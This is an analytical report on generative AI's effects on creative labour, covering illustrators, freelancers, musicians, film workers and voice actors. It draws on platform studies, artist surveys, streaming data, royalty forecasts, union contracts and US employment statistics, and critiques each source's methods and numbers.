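*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses the job histories of about 81,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelance marketplaces, from January 2022 to April 2023. Its difference-in-differences analysis compares freelancers who offered design, image editing or art with those in less affected work, such as data entry, administrative support and video editing. The comparison group excludes writers and editors because ChatGPT, which generates text and was released in November 2022, could also affect their work. The "after" period begins in April 2022, when OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2, and a rival, Midjourney, followed in July.

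Image freelancers' new jobs per month fell by 2.1% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%, both relative to the comparison group. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in earnings, calculated from the standard error, is about 1.5% to 9%. A separate analysis of writers, proofreaders and copyeditors after ChatGPT's launch showed almost the same declines, 2% in jobs and 5.2% in earnings. Coincidence is less likely because the two groups lost work after different launches. Both gaps were still widening when the data ended.

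The 2.1% probably understates the loss of jobs. Hui and colleagues analysed the inverse hyperbolic sine of the number of jobs, a function that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers and also accepts zero. A small change in a logarithm is roughly a percentage change. But the average freelancer starts a job only every two to three months, and the function does not behave like a logarithm at such low numbers. Going from one job to none lowers it by 0.88, so a fall of 0.021 corresponds to about 0.024 jobs a month. For someone who starts 0.4 jobs a month, that is a loss of about 6%. The paper's figures for writers also suggest that the percentage loss is understated. Their chance of starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its previous level.

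The data also cover only freelancers whose profiles were still active in April 2023, which leaves out anyone who had given up and closed their account. The average freelancer earned only about $200 a month on Upwork, so for many people it was a side income. A 5.2% fall from that average is about $10 a month.

Among freelancers who did image work, those with higher earnings before DALL-E 2 lost more jobs and income than others. Hui and colleagues also tried other measures of quality, such as client ratings and hourly rates, but many of the differences were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence only "suggestive". Their plain-language summary, Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, states without that caution that highly skilled freelancers suffered disproportionately. Higher earners may have lost more because AI helped weaker freelancers more and narrowed the gap in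 quality, or because the best-known freelancers kept their prices high when a cheap substitute appeared. Part of the difference may also be that freelancers with very few jobs had few to lose.

Not every study finds a loss in image work. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a paper on freelancers in Kenya, contrasts these results with a 2023 analysis by Jing Liu and colleagues, which found that demand fell for writing but not for images. Liu's team suggested that the image generators of the time were too narrow in scope.

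### Job postings and the objection about earlier trends

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, studied client demand rather than freelancers' earnings, using 1.2 million fixed-price job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large marketplace they do not name. In the year after image generators appeared, posts for image work fell by 17% relative to posts for data entry, audio services and video services. The relative fall was 18% for graphic design and 16% for 3D modelling. The overall fall was already 13% when ChatGPT launched, so ChatGPT cannot explain all of the decline.

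Plagiarism Today's *Does AI Replace Human Creators?* objects that postings were already falling before the tools arrived. Postings did fall in every category, but this would bias the result only if image work had already been falling faster than the comparison group. Demirci and colleagues tested for this and found no sign of it (*p* = 0.73), although a test with only five categories can easily miss a modest difference.

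A more serious doubt is that the 17% comes from an analysis that gives every country the same weight, so a small market counts as much as the United States. The paper's summary statistics allow a cruder comparison that pools all countries. Image work rose from 27.6% of posts before the generators appeared to 30.2% afterwards, while the comparison group rose from 12.2% to 13.5%. Posts for image work therefore went from 227 to 224 for every 100 posts in the comparison group, a relative fall of only about 1%.

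The crude figure isn't necessarily the better one, because a few large countries dominate it. But the size of the effect also depends on the statistical method. A model designed for counts gives a fall of 12%, and another gives a fall of 10%, which is significant only at the 10% level. Demand for image work probably weakened relative to other work in many countries, but the study doesn't show that 17% of the site's design jobs disappeared.

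By the paper's count, as few as a quarter of job posts led to a hire, so some of the decline in posts may reflect fewer requests for quotes rather than lost commissions. The published version of *Who Is AI Replacing?* adds that the remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and paid more. Among clients who posted both before and after ChatGPT's launch, the maximum budget for these jobs rose by 5.7% relative to the comparison group, but the number of bidders per job rose by 8.6%. These results do not cover image work.

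### Demand and prices since 2023

Both studies end in 2023, when image generators were much weaker than they are now. Liu, Matsuda and Burlacu (2026) found in Upwork's own report, *In-Demand Skills 2026*, that American clients' spending on "AI image generation and editing" rose by 95% between 2024 and 2025. Graphic design remained among the most sought-after skills. They also state that AI has not reduced demand for illustration or image editing, but they give no figure for this, and Upwork makes its money from freelance contracts.

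The 95% increase is hard to interpret without knowing how much money was involved. If spending on AI images rose from $1 million to $1.95 million, a 1% fall in a $95 million market for ordinary design would cancel the gain. The figures also don't show whether the illustrators who lost commissions got the new work. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) describes an earlier analysis of Upwork data, which found that AI was replacing simple, repetitive jobs while creating demand for AI-related ones. Creatives Unite's *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* lists simple graphic design among the services whose prices and demand have fallen most.

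Clients have also changed how they choose freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They measured how well a freelancer's profile, including education, work history and ratings, and hourly rate each predicted the number of contracts. After ChatGPT's release, the profile's importance fell by 7.8% in the most exposed kinds of work relative to unexposed work, while the hourly rate's rose by 1.1%. Work shifted towards cheaper freelancers, and the effects were largest at the end of the period.

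The exposure index in that study measures what language models can do, so it doesn't isolate the effect of image generators. But if clients care less about a designer's record, experienced designers lose the advantage that justified their higher fees. That would fit the pattern Hui and colleagues found.

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) reports interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, conducted between May and August 2025. One former graphic designer described an unwritten rule among his colleagues that nobody would design a logo for less than $5, but by the time of the interview people were charging $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers who underbid, and then AI and template sites such as Canva. At the new prices, a designer needs between 1.7 and 5 times as many orders to earn the same amount. AI may make that possible if it greatly speeds up the work, but only if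 there are enough orders, and every competitor has the same tools.

An AI generator can lower pay just by being available, like the virtual orchestra that Broadway producers never used. A freelancer who does search engine optimisation and social media marketing told Hasan that when she asked why an offer was so low, the client replied, "I can do this with AI, too." But only three of the 30 participants directly described pressure on prices, and Hasan recruited them all through personal contacts and Facebook groups.

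### A survey of professional visual artists

Platform data miss most commissions, because established illustrators usually work for publishers, studios and private clients who contact them directly. The main evidence on these artists comes from surveys.

*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 artists between October 2025 and January 2026. The researchers work at Carnegie Mellon University, and Jiang is also a professional illustrator. They recruited 35 of the artists through flyers at an artists' convention and through artists they trusted. The other 343 answered invitations on social media and had to prove they were professionals, for example with a portfolio. Three-quarters of the artists made their living mainly from art, and well over half lived in the United States.

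The artists' answers about their careers were mostly negative, but they varied with the question.

| Effect of generative AI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Fewer opportunities to earn income | 90% |
| Less job security or a less stable clientele | 75% |
| Disruption to employment or business | 61% |
| Less power to negotiate as an individual | 57% |
| Lower income | 54% |

The gap between the first and last rows is large. Many artists believed AI had reduced their opportunities but did not report that it had reduced their income, and 43% described its effect on their income as neutral. Some may have replaced lost clients or been judging the market in general. The survey did not establish how much money anyone had lost.

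About a third of the artists said that their clients or superiors encouraged them to use AI, about a third said that they discouraged it, and the rest reported neither. Encouragement was more common in regular employment. One artist's former boss had said that "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai". Freelancers more often had clients who discouraged AI because of concerns about copyright, quality or reputation. Publishers tended to forbid it, while advertising agencies were more relaxed. A third of the respondents said that clients or employers now expected faster work, while 65% had noticed no change.

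Most of the artists refused to use the tools. About 85% never used generative AI in their work, and 88% never used image generators. A few had tried early versions and stopped, either because the results were poor or because they learned that developers had trained the software on artists' work without permission. Others avoided updating Photoshop, gave up Adobe's software altogether or chose clients who wanted work made without AI. Refusing could be good for business, and one illustrator said the spread of AI pictures had brought in more customers, but it was riskier for employees whose managers insisted on using the tools.

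Checking portfolios kept out impostors but did not make the sample representative. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a survey about AI's impact on the workplace attracts people with strong negative opinions. In their sample, 99% disliked generative AI. In a December 2025 survey by the Japan Illustration Association, 59% of illustrators and 76% of manga artists disliked it, according to Unseen Japan's *20% of Japan's Manga Artists and Illustrators*. Attitudes may differ between the countries, but much of the gap probably comes from recruiting through the social networks of artists who oppose AI.

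### Two Japanese estimates of lost income

Two Japanese surveys asked artists whether AI had cost them income in the past year, and the figure in one was almost twice that in the other. The Freelance League of Japan published its results on 20 January 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Japanese artist earnings drop as generative AI rises*. The figures below come from The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. The newspaper Nikkei conducted the other survey with the Freelance Association, and Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports the results.

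| | Freelance League | Nikkei |
|---|---|---|
| Date of survey | October 2025 | March–April 2026 |
| Respondents | 24,991 | About 300 |
| Lost income because of AI | 12% | 22% |
| Lost about half or more | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| Income rose | – | 9% |

If Nikkei's 300 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, so chance alone would not explain the difference. The mix of occupations explains at most some of it. Nikkei surveyed visual creators, while the League also surveyed writers and others. Amber V reports in *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI "a serious threat"* that 71.3% of the League's respondents drew for a living. Even if everyone who lost income belonged to that group, they would make up only 17% of it.

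The surveys' answer options may also have treated small losses differently. The smallest loss in the League's published figures is 10%, so an illustrator whose income fell by 5% may have been counted as unaffected, while Nikkei's survey seems to have counted any decrease. This difference doesn't affect the figures for losses of half or more. For those losses, Nikkei's figure represents only about 13 people and is statistically compatible with the League's.

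The way respondents were recruited could have raised or lowered the result. The League ran its survey online, and Asia Business Daily does not explain how Nikkei found its respondents. Nikkei's partner appears to be the organisation that published Freelance Association Japan (2024), a survey on intellectual property that reached 472 people through the association's newsletter and social media accounts. If Nikkei used the same channels, it reached people who follow news about freelancing, and those with a complaint would have had more reason to reply. Nikkei also ran its survey about half a year after the League's, when the tools were better and more clients were using them, so part of the increase may be real.

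The choice of question affects the results much more than any of this. Among the League's respondents, 12% had lost income but 88.6% considered AI a threat to their livelihood. A survey of fears alone can therefore make displacement look several times more common than it is. In May 2023, an online survey of nearly 27,000 Japanese creators found that 58.5% were concerned about losing their jobs (The Japan Times, 2023). That percentage measures worry rather than lost work, although some respondents described cancelled contracts.

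In Nikkei's survey, the most common reason given for lower income was that companies had replaced orders with AI (40%), followed by competitors' use of AI (24%). If these percentages refer to the people whose income had fallen, about 9% of all respondents had lost orders because a client used AI instead. One illustrator said that companies were now generating generic icons and simple designs themselves. Artists in the League's survey described clients who kept hiring them but demanded that they use AI tools, meet shorter deadlines and accept lower fees.

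British surveys show more about who is affected than about how much they have lost. A survey of creative workers by Queen Mary University of London and its partners found that AI was affecting freelancers disproportionately and that women reported more negative effects than men, according to the university's *Key Findings*. As in Japan, respondents were more negative about the future than about what had already happened to them. *Hireillo's new State of Illustration 2025 report points to decline*, from downthetubes, describes a report suggesting that the number of illustrators has fallen. The report draws on about 1,500 creative professionals who answered over several years, but a volunteer survey is a weak basis for estimating how many illustrators there are.

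### Who reports gains

The most favourable results come from companies that sell the tools. Adobe's *Creatives say AI is helping them meet growing demand for content* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten creative professionals said generative AI had made their work better, and that on average they used it on more than 40% of their projects. In the Carnegie Mellon sample, by contrast, 85% never used it. Adobe's finding about quality also doesn't show whether artists earn more, since an illustrator may make better pictures with AI and still earn less if clients pay less for each one.

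Adobe's *How creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) found that most of the nearly 2,000 people it surveyed in the United States, Britain and Japan were neither enthusiasts nor opponents. This suggests that both earlier samples overrepresent people with strong opinions.

The type of work also seems to matter. In the Japan Illustration Association's survey, web and graphic designers tended to find AI useful, whereas illustrators and manga artists mostly disliked it. A web designer can put a generated picture into a page and still charge for the page, but an illustrator is selling the picture itself. Judging by the Bangladeshi prices, though, designers who sell simple logos are as exposed to competition from AI as illustrators are.

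Few artists report higher income. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, 54% said AI had lowered their income and 43% were neutral, so at most about 3% could have reported an increase. In Nikkei's survey, 9% said their income had risen, but more than twice as many had lost income to AI. Asia Business Daily does not report which artists gained income or how much.

### Correcting and directing AI images

Some clients now send artists an AI-generated picture instead of a written brief. A 3D artist in the Carnegie Mellon survey used clients' AI images as a starting point but refused to generate any. A Bangladeshi graphic designer told Hasan that many of her clients get an idea from AI and send it to her to redo. In such cases, the artist both corrects the image and decides how the finished picture should look.

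Hasan interprets this to mean that clients keep the cheap first draft and pay a person only for the smaller, harder part of the work that remains. Neither his interviews nor the Carnegie Mellon survey records what that work pays, and Upwork's report gives growth rates for AI image work but not hourly rates. We therefore can't tell whether these new roles pay better or worse than the commissions they replace.

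An illustrator's income from correcting generated images depends on how long each job takes and how many jobs she gets. For example, an illustrator might have charged $400 for a picture that took her eight hours, or $50 an hour. A client now sends her a generated draft and offers $150 to correct it. If the corrections take three hours, she still earns $50 an hour, but she needs almost three such jobs to replace one old commission. If she has to redraw most of the draft and the work takes six hours, she earns $25 an hour. With a fixed fee, she bears the risk that the draft is worse than it looks, much as visual effects companies working for fixed prices bore the cost of directors' changes.

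Artists who don't use AI now have the extra work of proving it. In Nikkei's survey, 24% said clients had asked them to prove they hadn't used AI. One artist in the Carnegie Mellon survey now records how they make most of their pictures, for fear of being falsely accused of using it.

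## Generated music, voices and film

Generated songs can take income from musicians on a streaming service even if nobody stops listening to those musicians, because one subscription fee covers everything on the service. Subscribers don't choose between paying an artist and using a generator, as a client who needs a logo does.

Music generators such as Suno and Udio turn a short written description into a complete song, with lyrics and vocals. By July 2024 Suno had 12 million users, who made about 860,000 tracks a day, according to PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024). Users can upload these tracks to the streaming services where professional musicians earn royalties.

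### How streaming services divide royalties

Streaming services pass on about 70% of their revenue to artists and labels, according to ProMarket. They divide this money according to each rights holder's share of total streams.

Suppose the royalty pool is $100 million and AI tracks account for 2% of streams. Those tracks earn $2 million, and other rights holders get $98 million instead of the full $100 million.

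Who bears the loss depends on where the AI streams come from. If people play generated piano music in place of recordings by pianists, the pianists lose the entire $2 million and other musicians earn the same as before. If the AI streams are extra plays, for example by people who used to work in silence, every rights holder loses 2% of their income, even though no musician loses a listener. Both cases assume that the pool stays the same size. If AI music attracted enough new subscribers to raise it to a little over $102 million, the other rights holders would lose nothing as a group.

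The same rule makes fraud profitable. A fraudster can upload tracks and have software play them repeatedly, and each fake play takes a share of the pool. Ten thousand tracks with 100 plays each earn as much as one track with a million plays, so a fraudster who uses a generator to make many tracks can spread the fake plays thinly enough to avoid attention.

### Uploads and streams on Deezer

The French streaming service Deezer has used software since January 2025 to detect tracks made entirely by AI. It received about 30,000 such tracks a day in September 2025 and 75,000 in April 2026, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. By June 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all new music on peak days, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Deezer repeated these figures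 in October.

AI tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer. In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. Deezer removes fraudulent streams before it divides the pool. In the example above, that would reduce the AI tracks' share from 2% to about 0.3%, and other rights holders would lose about $300,000. A service that failed to detect the fraud would pay out the full $2 million, including $1.7 million to fraudsters.

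Uploads are therefore a poor measure of displacement. A track that nobody plays earns nothing and takes nothing from other musicians, and Deezer has announced that it will delete AI tracks that go six months without a stream. Uploads of non-AI tracks do not seem to have fallen in early 2026. AI tracks made up 39% of deliveries in January, or 60,000 a day, and 44% in April. That leaves about 94,000 other tracks a day in January and 95,000 in April.

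However, AI music may be more popular than the contrast between half of uploads and 1–3% of streams suggests. New tracks by human musicians also compete with decades of older recordings, so they too have a smaller share of streams than of uploads. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so their share of streams could be higher on services that promote them.

The figures also depend on Deezer's own detection software, which it sells to other companies. Deezer says the software misses about two in every 1,000 AI tracks, but Michigan Public (2025) reported that it could recognise only the output of certain generators and that people could get around it.

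Some generated music finds an audience. The Velvet Sundown, an invented band, passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025 before its operators confirmed that the music was AI-generated, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*.

Other uploaders exploit the names of real musicians. Sony Music said in March 2026 that it had asked streaming services to remove more than 135,000 AI songs that impersonated its artists. Murphy Campbell, a folk musician from North Carolina, found AI-cloned covers of her songs on her Spotify profile. Someone else then claimed ownership of her genuine recordings on YouTube. An impersonator can seriously reduce one musician's income without noticeably changing AI's share of all streams.

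### Background music and music libraries

Shops, advertisers and producers of low-budget television often need music that the audience will hardly notice. They can license a stock recording from a music library or commission an inexpensive piece. Because the audience does not choose the artist, the composer's name adds little value, and a music generator can compete on price and speed alone.

Part of the streaming market works in a similar way. According to PMP Strategy, 41 of the 100 most-followed playlists on Spotify are for a mood or activity, such as studying or drinking coffee. People listening to these playlists may not know who made the music.

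Social media companies can supply background music themselves. TikTok's owner bought Jukedeck, an AI music company, in 2019. Meta has offered video makers a free music library since 2017 and released a music generator, AudioCraft, in 2023. A video maker who uses free music no longer needs to license a track from a composer.

PMP Strategy forecasts that the market for library and background music will grow from €5 billion in 2023 to €7.8 billion by 2028, and that AI music will then account for 57% of it, or about €4.5 billion. Sales of human-made music would be about €3.3 billion, a third less than in 2023.

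This forecast multiplies a projected market by an assumed AI share, without modelling a fall in prices. Suppose buyers used AI for 57 of every 100 tracks, and each of those cost a tenth as much as a human-made one. AI tracks would account for only about 12% of spending, but composers would have lost more than half of their sales. The share of spending can therefore greatly understate displacement when AI tracks are much cheaper.

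Royalty statistics do not show how much of this has happened. Composers receive royalties through collecting societies, which charge broadcasters, shops and streaming services for the use of their members' work. The societies' global figures combine royalties from background music and concerts. This combined figure rose by 7.7% in 2025, according to *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen* (Schlinger, 2026), but growth in concerts could hide a decline in background music.

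### How listeners respond to a label

Musicians may have more protection where listeners care who made a song. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement tested this in three studies with German-speaking participants (*When Music is Made by AI*, 2026).

A survey of 2,000 people in 2018 and 2021, before most of them had any experience of generative AI, found that a majority did not object to AI music. In a 2024 study, 425 people rated electronic dance music, with and without vocals. Some of them learned that AI had made it, but this did not lower their ratings of individual songs or playlists.

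The third study, also in 2024, had 1,248 participants who regularly listened to pop or electronic dance music. The researchers independently varied whether a person or AI had made a song and whether they told the listener which. Participants generally could not hear the difference. Without a label, they slightly preferred the AI songs and were willing to pay as much for them as for human-made ones. When told that AI had made a song, they were less keen to hear it again and would pay less for it. Pop listeners accounted for most of this effect.

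The dance music results suggest that the penalty for AI depends on the genre. Other experiments have also had mixed results. Sarah Wu and Kevin Holmes played instrumental pieces to American listeners and asked whether they had imagined a story. According to Music Business Worldwide, listeners imagined fewer and less engaging stories when a piece was labelled "Composer: AI", even when a person had composed it. A pop music study described in PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias* found no evidence of a bias against AI.

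Deezer reports that 97% of 9,000 people in eight countries failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human-made song. The company does not explain how it scored the test. If people had to classify all three songs correctly, one in eight would have passed by guessing, so a 3% pass rate would mean they did worse than chance.

Listeners' lower willingness to pay for songs labelled as AI-generated does not automatically protect musicians on streaming services. A subscriber who thinks less of a song after reading the label still generates the same royalty by playing it. The label helps other musicians only if people skip the song, choose another one or demand a service without AI music. It is even less likely to help composers of background music, since customers in a shop see no label.

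Many AI labels depend on honest disclosure. Those that Apple Music and Spotify introduced in 2026, for example, rely on record companies and distributors to say when they have used AI.

### The forecast for authors' societies

The most widely cited forecast of losses comes from a study for CISAC, the International Confederation of Societies of Authors and Composers. In December 2024, CISAC announced that generative AI put 24% of music creators' income and 21% of audiovisual creators' income at risk by 2028. CISAC's 228 member societies represent more than five million creators, according to its *Global Collections Report 2025* (2025).

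The consulting firm PMP Strategy produced the forecast. For music, it projected what the societies would collect in 2028 without AI, then multiplied the royalties from each source by the share it expected AI to take. The table shows the calculation, with losses worked out from the rounded figures.

| Source of music royalties | Collections in 2028 without AI | Assumed loss | Amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|
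| Streaming and other digital uses | €6.9 billion | 30% | €2.1 billion |
| Television and radio | €3.5 billion | 22% | €0.8 billion |
| Concerts and background music | €4.2 billion | 21% | €0.9 billion |
| CDs and video | €0.4 billion | 21% | €0.1 billion |
| Other | €0.7 billion | Almost none | – |
| Total | €15.8 billion | 24% | €3.8 billion |

The percentages in the third column determine the result, and they are judgements rather than measurements. PMP Strategy based them on interviews and workshops with collecting societies and others in the industry, and checked its assumptions with CISAC, which had a political aim. It says it commissioned the study to show how much value copyright works bring to AI companies, and it used the results to call for stronger protection of creators.

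*AI and Music*, an earlier study for the German and French societies GEMA and SACEM, forecast a similar loss of up to 27%. It provides limited independent support because it also relied on expert interviews and was funded by societies with the same interest.

The 24% loss is relative to a future without AI, not to current income. If the forecast were exactly right, music creators would receive about €12 billion in 2028, slightly more than the €11.8 billion the societies collected in 2023. Their nominal income would barely grow over those five years while the market grew, and their income after inflation would fall.

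### What the societies have collected since

Music collections reached €12.59 billion in 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Global songwriter royalty collections reached $13.6bn in 2024, up 7.2%, CISAC reports*. This was slightly above the €12.4 billion that PMP Strategy had projected assuming no losses to AI.

In the 2025 figures, collections for all types of work rose by 11.3% to €15.5 billion. Schlinger reports that about 52% of the increase came from a new member, the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects streaming royalties in the United States. Those royalties existed before, but CISAC had not counted them. Without the new member, growth was about 5.4%.

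If music again accounted for 90% of the total, it brought in about €14 billion, or €13.1 billion without the new member. PMP Strategy had projected €13.2 billion if generative AI did not exist, so the societies' music income was still close to that projection.

Digital collections, where harm from AI should have appeared first, grew by about 12% in 2025, even excluding the new member. PMP Strategy had expected creators' share of streaming revenue to fall from 8.2% in 2023 to 7.5% in 2025, which would have cut their streaming income by about 9% compared with a market without AI. Television and radio royalties fell by about 3%, but audiences have been moving to streaming for years, so AI is not the obvious explanation.

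These results count against the forecast's early years, but not necessarily against its figure for 2028, when the predicted losses are much larger. More subscribers and higher prices also raised digital royalties in 2024, and such growth can hide losses to AI. The wider recording industry's revenue still rose by 6.4% to $31.7 billion in 2025, according to KBC's *Key highlights from IFPI Global Music Report 2026* (2026).

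Total collections also don't show how income is shared. Divided equally, €15.5 billion would give each of the five million creators about €3,100 a year, before the societies deduct their costs and publishers take their share. The total could rise because a few successful songwriters earned more, even if thousands of library composers lost work.

The audiovisual forecast is harder to check because royalties gathered by collecting societies account for only about €0.1 billion of the €4.5 billion at risk. About €3.1 billion would be lost from producers' payments to screenwriters and directors, and €1.3 billion from payments for translation, adaptation and subtitling. PMP Strategy expects translators and adapters to lose 56% of their income, screenwriters 20% and directors 15%.

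SACD, a French society for film, television and theatre authors, collected less in 2025 because of a decline in audiovisual work, according to Satellifacts' *SACD : niveau record des répartitions et baisse des perceptions en 2025* (2026). But it paid authors a record amount that year. A fall in one society's collections is weak evidence about AI, especially when payments to its members were rising.

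### AI and the fall in film production

Film and television workers lost a lot of work after 2022, but the largest losses came too early for AI to be the main cause. The Writers Guild of America West counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42% fewer than the season before. Streaming companies were ordering fewer series after years of heavy spending, and a strike stopped writers' work from May to September 2023. Text generators existed by then, but OpenAI did not release its video generator Sora to the public until December 2024.

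Comparing occupations that depend on the same productions could separate the two causes. A drop in the number of series should hurt both camera crews and dubbing writers, whereas software that translates dialogue should hurt mainly the dubbing writers. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

Most of the evidence comes from individual productions and interviews. In July 2025 Netflix said that generative AI had helped complete a shot of a collapsing building in the Argentine series *El Eternauta* ten times faster than conventional effects tools would have. It added that the series could not have afforded the shot otherwise. If so, AI did not take this job from effects artists. But a series with enough money to hire them could use the same method to hire fewer, and a tenfold saving in labour would require a very large increase in demand to keep employment level.

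In March 2025 Amazon began offering AI-assisted dubbing, with people checking the results, on 12 films and series that it said would not otherwise have been dubbed. Such dubs can create some extra work for translators and sound editors, but not for voice actors if a synthetic voice speaks the lines. Once the system works well enough, distributors can also use it for titles that human actors would otherwise have dubbed.

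The CISAC forecast does not cover these losses because PMP Strategy excluded voice cloning, which it considered mainly a matter of performers' rights. The forecast's 56% figure applies to the people who translate and adapt dialogue, not to voice actors.

For *The Starving Artist vs. A.I*, Petre and Ticona spent a year interviewing screenwriters, voice actors, authors and visual artists. They argue that AI is most likely to replace the routine work that supports artists early in their careers, such as taking notes in a television writers' room. The illustrator Karla Ortiz told them that she could not have become an artist without early jobs colouring comics and making art for games, and that many people now cannot find such jobs.

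If Petre and Ticona are right, established artists could keep their jobs for some years while fewer newcomers learn the trade. Their interviews make this plausible but cannot show how many entry-level jobs have disappeared. This would differ from the arrival of computer animation, when studios retrained some experienced artists but dismissed many.

### What the union contracts protect

American film and television unions have concentrated on consent, pay and credit rather than on banning AI. Under the Writers Guild's 2023 agreement, studios could not treat AI as a writer or use a generated draft to reduce a writer's credit. They had to disclose when material they gave writers was AI-generated, and could not require writers to use AI to write. The agreement also set minimum numbers of writers for many series. Like the minimum orchestra sizes on Broadway, these staffing minimums protected jobs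 on each production but did not require studios to order more productions.

The actors' 2023 agreement required a performer's consent for digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of the performer's voice or appearance. If a studio made a replica during a film and used it for additional scenes in that film, it had to pay for the days the performer would have worked. For an actor who earns $1,200 a day, a replica that saves three days of filming still means a payment of $3,600, so the studio saves nothing on her wages. It may still save on set costs and on the crew, who are not paid for the lost days.

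A synthetic performer that resembles no particular actor presents a harder problem because the studio needs nobody's consent. The 2023 agreement required studios to notify the actors' union and bargain over such uses, but did not prohibit them.

Video game performers won similar rules on consent and disclosure in 2025, after a strike that lasted almost a year. They also gained the right to suspend consent for new replica material during a strike. Without that right, a company with a usable copy of an actor's voice could continue recording without the actor, which would weaken performers' bargaining power.

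The Animation Guild's 2024 agreement gave artists weaker protection, based on notice and consultation. Animators may worry less about having one performance copied than about software that lets a studio employ fewer people, and a right to consultation does not prevent that.

Writers at media companies have also struggled to win AI protections. Sam Wheeler, executive director of the Writers Guild of America East, told Petre and Ticona that employers resisted these terms as stubbornly as demands over health care costs. Many employers had no concrete plan for using AI but did not want a contract to restrict them later.

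These terms are not evidence of how much work the contracts have preserved. The contracts also do not cover non-union productions, and many voice actors work under individual agreements with clients such as advertisers and training companies.

### New work and licensing income

Some musicians use AI to make work that was previously difficult or impossible. Pons, Zukowski and colleagues (2025), in *Music and Artificial Intelligence*, collected 337 works by artists who used it, including 212 singles, 41 albums and 51 live performances. Most of the artists used AI for parts of the music, such as a bass line or an unusual sound, rather than to generate a whole song. The country singer Randy Travis, who lost his voice after a stroke, used AI-generated vocals to release his first new song in more than a decade.

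The collection shows how artists use the tools, but not whether they earn more. Pons and colleagues work for Stability AI, which develops generators, and they excluded casual users. The number of works per year has stayed fairly steady since about 2020, so the collection provides no evidence of a rapidly growing new profession.

A few singers, including Holly Herndon, Grimes and Sevdaliza, license AI models of their voices and ask for around half of the royalties from songs that use them. This lets them earn money from a song without recording it. If such licences became common, they could produce a superstar effect, because a well-known singer could license her voice to thousands of producers at once, while few people would pay for the voice of an unknown backing vocalist.

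Creators can also earn money when developers train AI on their work. PMP Strategy gives the example of Genario, a screenwriting tool whose developer has agreed to pay authors for the use of their works under a licence from SACD. In music, Universal reached a settlement and licensing agreement with Udio in October 2025, and Warner reached one with Suno the following month. The companies did not publish how much individual musicians would receive.

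Like the players recorded for a sample library, a musician who licenses recordings to an AI developer for a fixed sum earns nothing more from later use, and the resulting generator may compete with her for years. A share of the developer's revenue would keep paying her as the generator spread, but it would replace her lost income only if the share was large enough.

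## Artists' employment and earnings in national statistics since 2022

If generative AI displaces artists on a large scale, national statistics should eventually show it. They cover whole occupations, including artists who never sell through a website. But they come out slowly, and they don't separate the effect of AI from everything else that has affected creative work since 2022.

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, by Christos Makridis (*Journal of Cultural Economics*, 2026), is the most direct attempt to isolate that effect for American artists. Makridis found no clear fall in earnings in the artistic occupations most exposed to language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The results for employment were mixed, and hours worked rose.

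### Comparing artistic occupations with each other

Because ChatGPT reached everyone at once, Makridis compared more exposed artistic occupations with less exposed ones. He used the exposure index from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, 2023), which covers tasks that a language model could perform or substantially help with. The index does not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them, so a composer who drafts arrangements with AI has the same score as one whose clients use AI and no longer hire her.

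The scores below come from Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, a summary for the polling company Gallup.

| Occupation | Exposure score |
|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | 0.70 |
| Special effects artists and animators | 0.54 |
| Art directors; producers and directors; disc jockeys | about 0.50 |
| Craft artists; choreographers | 0.27–0.28 |
| Actors | 0.18 |
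| Dancers | 0.04 |

The method is a form of difference-in-differences. In simplified form, the logarithm of earnings in an occupation in a given year is

*y* = *a* + *c* + *bE*,

where *a* is the occupation's usual level, *c* is the change that year in all artistic occupations, *E* is the exposure score and *b* is the effect of exposure in that year. If *b* were −0.10 in 2023, composers' earnings would have fallen by between 6% and 7% relative to dancers', because their scores differ by 0.66.

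Makridis applied this comparison to two sources for 2017–2024. In the federal payroll survey, the estimated effect on earnings was slightly positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero. Employment grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations in 2023, but only in some versions of the analysis.

The second source, the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, includes the self-employed. In it, earnings in more exposed occupations rose modestly in 2023 but lost part of that gain in 2024. Hours worked rose more clearly, starting in 2022, and were still higher in 2024.

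Longer hours with little extra income may not leave artists better off. If hours rose by 5% and annual earnings by 1%, for example, hourly pay would fall by nearly 4%. *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* (Association for Cultural Economics International), Makridis's summary for other researchers, suggests that artists may be spending more time on experiments, revisions and coordination before that work raises their pay.

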